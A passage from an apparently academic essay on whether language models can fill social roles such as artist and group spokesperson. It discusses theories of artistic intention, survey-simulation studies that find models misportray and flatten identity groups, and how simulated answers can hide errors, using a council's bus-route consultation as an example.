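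Manuscripts might test the same ability better. Many authors leave drafts, so a tester could show the model two versions of a line and ask which one the author kept. This question would have a definite answer, and recall would not help if the drafts had never been published. But the test would measure only how well the model knows one author's taste, and authors sometimes keep the worse line.

### Whether an artist needs something to say

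Some philosophers and writers think that no imitation, however good, could show that a model understands the artist's role, because an artist has to mean something by her work. R. G. Collingwood distinguished art from craft in *The Principles of Art* (1938). He argued that a craftsman, such as a carpenter making a table, knows what he is making before he starts, while an artist finds out what she feels only by expressing it. On this view, a model asked for a sad poem about rain is at best doing craft, since someone else has decided what the poem should do.

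The fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in the *New Yorker* in 2024 that art results from a very large number of choices. A person who types a short request makes only a few of them, and the model has to fill in the rest, either with an average of what other writers have chosen or by imitating one of them. Chiang's argument is stronger against a person who types the request and claims to be the artist than against the model, which does select every word. The dispute is over whether those selections amount to choices.

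W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. If they are right, a language model's poem can succeed even if the model meant nothing by it, but that success doesn't show that the model understands poetry. Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined waves that leave a stanza of Wordsworth on a beach. They thought the marks would not be words unless somebody had meant them. Someone who disagreed and enjoyed the stanza would still not conclude that the sea understands poetry.

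A reader can ask a language model to change a poem, which she can't ask of the sea. If she says the second verse is sentimental, the model can make only that verse plainer, or make every verse plainer and ruin the poem. Taste in this sense is the ability to tell which of two versions serves the purpose better, and a tester can look for it without deciding whether the model has feelings to express.

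The requirement to have something to say seems too strong for the role as people practise it. Court poets wrote to order, as do writers of greeting cards and advertising jingles. Suppose a widow asks a poet for verses to read at her husband's funeral. The poet needn't grieve for him but does need to find out what he was like. A model that immediately produces four rhyming verses about his warm smile has failed if people loved him for his sarcasm. It would do better to ask for a story about him. The widow can also say with authority that the poem is wrong, and most tests of machine poetry include no one who can do that.

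Understanding the artist's role therefore seems to require taste but probably not a message of one's own, although Collingwood would say that someone with taste but no message is a craftsman. There is still little evidence about whether models have taste, because most experiments have measured which finished work readers like. Very few have tested whether a model can recognise and improve its own bad lines.

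### Speaking for other people

A voice speaks for a person or a group, as a union representative or a court interpreter does. This is a social role in the full sense, with a duty to the people whose views it conveys. Those people can often replace a human representative who misrepresents them. Researchers and companies now use language models as voices, most often by telling a model to answer a survey as a particular kind of person.

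Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, compared the answers of four models with those of 3,200 people, for 16 demographic identities. They found two main faults. The models misportrayed groups, often giving answers closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members said themselves. They also flattened groups, giving answers that varied much less than real members' answers.

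Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace both faults to training. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" occurs mostly in text about blind people rather than by them. A model that continues from that phrase will tend to describe blindness as an outsider would. This is a failure of the fourth ability, seeing the other parties' positions, and it is hard to notice because the outsiders who read the answers share the same view. Replacing the group label with a name common in the group reduced the misportrayal in some cases.

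Flattening can happen even if the model knows exactly what a group thinks. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy and 40% oppose it, and nothing in the instructions distinguishes supporters from opponents. A model that answers "support" for every simulated member will match 60% of the real people, but it will report that the group is unanimous. A model that answers at random in the right proportions will report the group correctly but match fewer individuals:

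$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

A developer who chooses the model with more matches will therefore choose the one that erases the minority.

More information about each person would ease the conflict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, replaced the label with a two-hour interview. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. A language model read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as if it were that person. Its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a score of 0.85.

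The score of 0.85 is impressive, but the model already scored 0.71 when it had only the person's demographic details, so a large part of the 0.85 comes from answers that are easy to guess. The interview also let people state many of their opinions directly, so the model could sometimes report a view without inferring it. Still, the model was speaking for real people who had answered the same questions, which is the right way to test a voice. It is less clear that such a model could predict what those people would do, since a character's stated views are a poor guide to its choices.

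### Simulated people and real answers

Post-training may make models worse at this role. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe what a simulator of human conversation has to reproduce:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Here $u$ is the next thing the person says, $c$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is everything about the speaker that the conversation doesn't settle, such as her mood and beliefs. If two messages about a late train could come from either a furious commuter or a resigned one, the simulator should produce both kinds of commuter, each as often as it occurs. Kang and colleagues argue that base models come close to this because they learned from many kinds of writers, while post-training pushes them towards the single voice of an assistant.

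To test the argument, the researchers compared seven openly available models of modest size before post-training (the base models) and after it. The models had to continue real conversations as the human speaker. The base models came closer to the variety of what people had written. For the post-trained models, their own replies were much more predictable than the real people's, whereas for the base models the two were about equally predictable. But the base models sometimes strayed from the subject or from what the speaker wanted. The best results came from having a base model write several replies and a post-trained model pick one without changing it.

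Most of these comparisons measure the variety and likelihood of language. A simulator could reproduce every way nurses complain about their rotas and still wrongly predict which rota they would vote for. The advantage of base models might also be smaller for the largest commercial systems, which Kang and colleagues did not test.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) looked at opinions more directly. He had six models answer a moral questionnaire as people from 19 countries and cultures, 50 times for each, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. He concludes that the models flatten moral differences between cultures, but his results are more mixed. Mistral 7B gave statistically distinguishable answers for different cultures on only 2 of the 36 questions, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 34. All the models represented Japanese respondents badly.

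The statistics are also a poor guide to whether a model represents people well. Münker's test compares the differences between cultures with the variation within each one. A model that gives nearly the same answer all 50 times for Japan, and a slightly different one all 50 times for Belgium, will pass easily, even though it has lost the variation among people in both countries. Passing shows only that the instruction changed the answer. To judge whether the new answer is more accurate, we have to compare it with those of real respondents, and Qwen 2.5 7B matched them best of the six models. The models are now old, and small ones did not always do worse than large ones from the same family.

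### Where a mistake shows and where it stays hidden

When an AI system plays an engine, such as a terminal, its mistakes show sooner than when it plays an artist or a voice. A wrong file listing looks as professional as a right one, but anyone, expert or not, can type the same commands into a real terminal and compare. The mistake may go unnoticed while the commands print nothing, but it shows as soon as a command depends on a file the listing got wrong.

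With an artist, the main difficulty is that people can't agree on what counts as a mistake. Hidden mistakes are less of a problem, because readers form an opinion of a poem immediately and can see a clumsy line. Casual readers may keep enjoying poems that say very little, but it isn't obvious that they are wrong to. Mistakes are easier to agree on when a work has a definite purpose, as the widow's poem does, or a strict form. A sestina repeats six end-words in a fixed order, so a model that gets the order wrong has made an error as plain as the one in the listing.

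A model's fluent answers hide its mistakes longest when it speaks for a group. Suppose a council wants to know what the tenants of a housing estate think of a new bus route, and asks a language model to answer as 500 of them. The simulated tenants mention fares, safety and the walk to the stop, which all sound right to the council. The real tenants' main objection is that the last bus leaves twenty minutes before the late shift ends at the warehouse where many of them work. No single simulated answer is wrong, since some tenant probably does worry about fares, but together the answers omit the main objection. The council may not discover this until the route is running and the buses are empty.

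The council is also unlikely to catch the mistake earlier, because it used the model to avoid the expense of asking tenants. It could still ask 30 randomly chosen tenants before looking at the simulated answers. If eight of them mention the warehouse and none of the 500 simulated tenants does, the council learns about the late shift and knows not to rely on the model for the other tenants.
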